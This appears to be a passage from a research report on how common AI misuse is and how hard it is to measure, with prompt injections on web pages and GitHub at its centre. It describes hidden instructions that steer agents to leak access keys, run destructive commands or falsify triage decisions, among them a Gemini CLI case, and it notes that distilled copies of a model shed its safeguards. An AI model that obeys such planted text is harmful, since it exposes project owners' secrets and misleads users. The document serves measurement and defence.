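The share of injections that count as malicious depends on the definition. Khodayari and colleagues class all attempts to disrupt an AI as offensive, but a site owner who feeds nonsense to a crawler may only want to stop it from copying the site. The clearest attacks are the 13 attempts at data theft and the 157 disruptive injections meant to make the AI run harmful commands, such as deleting a database. Together they are about 1% of the total. Adding the promotional injections, which can mislead an AI's user, raises the share to about 11%.

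The true number of injections is higher, because the search missed unusual wording, most languages other than English, text in images, and pages behind a login. It would also miss a site that shows its hidden instructions only to AI agents.

Google scanned several monthly editions of the same archive, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google found few attempts to steal data and little sophistication. Many of the injections seemed to be pranks or experiments by individual site owners.

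Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, found a more alarming mix in its own monitoring data. In its 2026 report *Fooling AI Agents*, 28.6% of injections tried to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data, and 9.5% to get forbidden content past an AI moderator. Unit 42 does not say how many pages it examined, so these percentages cannot be used to estimate how common injections are on the web. It also rates severity by what the attacker wanted, whether or not the attempt could work, so a crude line telling any passing AI to delete its database counts as critical.

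### How often models obey

One of Unit 42's cases was a page selling military glasses at a fake discount. It contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve the page. The scam was real, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad checker.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injections from their collection in a laboratory. They gave 13 models each injected page in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 8% for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden. For closed models it was 0.6% across all formats.

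Combining this with the first count suggests that a model summarising random pages would follow a planted instruction about once every 8 million pages. The estimate is very rough, since the trials gave rare and common injections equal weight. The models also had no tools, so the trials measured how often an injection changed a summary, not how often it would have made an agent do something harmful.

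### Attacks on programmers' agents

Attackers have more to gain from an agent that holds passwords or can change software. Many projects on GitHub now use agents to sort bug reports and review proposed changes, and anyone with an account can write text that these agents read. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from people but passes to agents. The material was mostly from June to September 2026.

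They found 2,281 items with hidden text meant for an AI. Two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents, and many of the others set rules for contributors' agents or adjusted the style of an AI reviewer. Only 43 were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items searched. Nineteen of these tried to steal secrets such as access keys, 16 tried to make the agent do a job for the attacker, and 8 tried to falsify its decision about a report or a proposed change.

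The attackers chose their targets carefully, which the average doesn't show. Nineteen of the attacks were on projects belonging to large AI, cloud or software companies, and nine named internal tools or output fields of the agent they targeted. Four were on Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent whose project had received fewer than 29,000 reports and proposed changes by the time of the fourth attack. That is at least one attack per 7,300 items, hundreds of times the average for GitHub.

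In one of the Gemini CLI attacks, an ordinary-looking bug report contained a hidden instruction telling the agent that detects duplicate reports to copy the project's access key to a place where it could leak. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline on five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None of the attacks worked when software removed the hidden comments before the model read the text. This filtering needs few resources and runs on the server, but it also deletes the notes that projects leave for their own agents.

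Some of the 43 may have come from researchers seeking a reward for finding flaws. Six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works, although thieves could use them too. Attacks showed no clear upward trend over the four months, whereas projects' notes to their own agents became five times as common.

The study also shows how misleading an automatic count can be. After the researchers removed text copied from projects' templates, a language model still labelled 1,019 items as attacks. Human reviewers confirmed only 32 of these and found 11 more that the model had put in another category. Without the review, the published figure would have been about 24 times as high. Nakibly and Babo published the smaller number even though they had a commercial reason to prefer the larger one, since they work for Radware, which sells protection for AI agents.

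### Criminals' own tools

Criminals appear to be taking up prompt injection. In March 2026, the internet company Cloudflare found programs on its own platform with hidden instructions meant to mislead the AI that checks for malicious code (*Adversarial deception*, 2026). In August, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents this way. Wiz observed three patterns of attack, including injection attempts sent blindly to the software used to build agents (*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*).

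None of this evidence shows how often attacks happen. Criminals also exaggerate what they sell. Bitsight, a company that monitors criminal forums, followed discussions of jailbreaks from July 2025 to July 2026 and found that much of the material was unverified and often useless. It did see the aims shift from getting a model to say something forbidden to getting help with parts of a real attack.

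Attackers' own records are better evidence when researchers can get them. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a Cisco study of hackers' conversations with AI tools. One French-speaking hacker, whom Cisco judged to be a novice or intermediate programmer, used AI to build a system that exploited a publicly known software flaw. The system scanned 9,180 computers and took passwords or other data from 54. Researchers can use such logs to study misuse of any model, but only by attackers whose records someone has found.

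### Two million traceable secrets

Dragos, which helped investigate the Monterrey water utility intrusion, tested what happens to text after a customer sends it to an AI service. Its researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used services between July and November 2026, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Each prompt contained web addresses and canary tokens that appeared in no other prompt, so the researchers could trace any use of one to the prompt it came from. Canary tokens are fake login details that alert their owner when somebody tries them.

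Outsiders opened some of the addresses and tried some of the fake AWS keys. The keys are stronger evidence, because a security scanner may open an address automatically, but a login attempt means that someone, or someone's software, took the key from the prompt. Dragos reported signs that attackers had broken into providers. It also reported that companies on inference marketplaces had read customers' prompts without permission. An inference marketplace passes each request to one of several companies that run the model, so the customer may not know whose server receives the text.

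BagheeraAltered, a security newsletter, shows that prompts leaked but does not name the services or say how many secrets outsiders used. Readers therefore cannot tell from it how often prompts leak or whether to avoid a particular provider.

The study still shows that keeping a safeguard out of the user's reach does not protect the user's text from everyone else. A marketplace adds another company that could read the text or lose it to a thief. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) mentions claims on underground forums that attackers may pick up prompts and AI-generated data during other break-ins. These are only claims, but they are another reason to keep working passwords out of prompts and to limit how long a provider stores prompts.

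### What providers can count

Providers can count the accounts they ban and the campaigns they block, but these counts depend on their enforcement as well as on the amount of misuse. If one provider bans 1,000 accounts and another bans 100, the second may have fewer criminals among its customers, or it may be worse at finding them.

Counting accounts is also a poor way to count attackers. One person can open many accounts, and a thief using a stolen key appears in the records as the key's owner. The attacker in the Mexican government breaches used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so adding the two companies' bans together would count that campaign twice.

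Distillation, or copying a model through its answers, is especially hard to count. A rival may ask only ordinary questions about programming or mathematics and can spread them over many accounts. The provider has to infer the purpose from the pattern of questions, and a careful copier can look like a group of busy customers.

A rival that copies a model can also get its abilities without its safeguards. As with stolen weights, the provider's classifiers and account bans do not cover the copy. The copy learns to refuse only if its training examples include refusals, and the rival can delete those. The provider's filters keep forbidden answers out of the examples, but a model that has learned chemistry or programming from permitted answers may be able to use that knowledge to answer requests the provider would have blocked.

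### Why the placements cannot be compared

Public databases of AI incidents cover more than one company, but they depend largely on what journalists and researchers report. A chatbot that insults a celebrity is more likely to be recorded than a fraud whose victim never learns that AI was involved. Entries can also be added late. The Shanghai tax scheme began in 2018, but AVID's entry dates from 2023. A rise in entries may therefore reflect more misuse, more press interest or more volunteers adding old cases.

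Misuse of downloaded models leaves even less evidence, because no provider sees it. Nobody knows the total amount of use either, and download counts are a poor guide to it. Wiz reports that businesses run their own models in 63% of the cloud environments it studied, so even a good estimate of harmful use would have to be compared with a large and unknown amount of legitimate use.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a provider handles 10 million requests and detects 200 harmful ones. If it catches between 10% and 80% of misuse, the true number is between 250 and 2,000, or 25 to 200 per million requests, which is a wide but useful range. Suppose also that police trace 20 crimes to downloaded models. Those 20 could be nearly all such crimes or one in a thousand, and they could come from a million requests or a billion. Comparing 200 with 20 would make downloaded models look ten times safer,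 when the whole difference might come from the provider's better record-keeping.

Better records would not fully solve the problem, because someone planning a crime has a reason to prefer a model without monitoring. A higher rate of misuse among downloaded models would therefore partly reflect who uses them. To find out how much harm server-side safeguards prevent, researchers would also need to know how many blocked users give up and how many switch to another model.

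Investigators can avoid part of this difficulty by starting from the harm and working back to the tool. This is how they identified modified open-weight models as the most common source of synthetic images of child sexual abuse, because the images circulate and can be examined. The method works less well for fraudulent letters or advice, which may carry no trace of the model that generated them.
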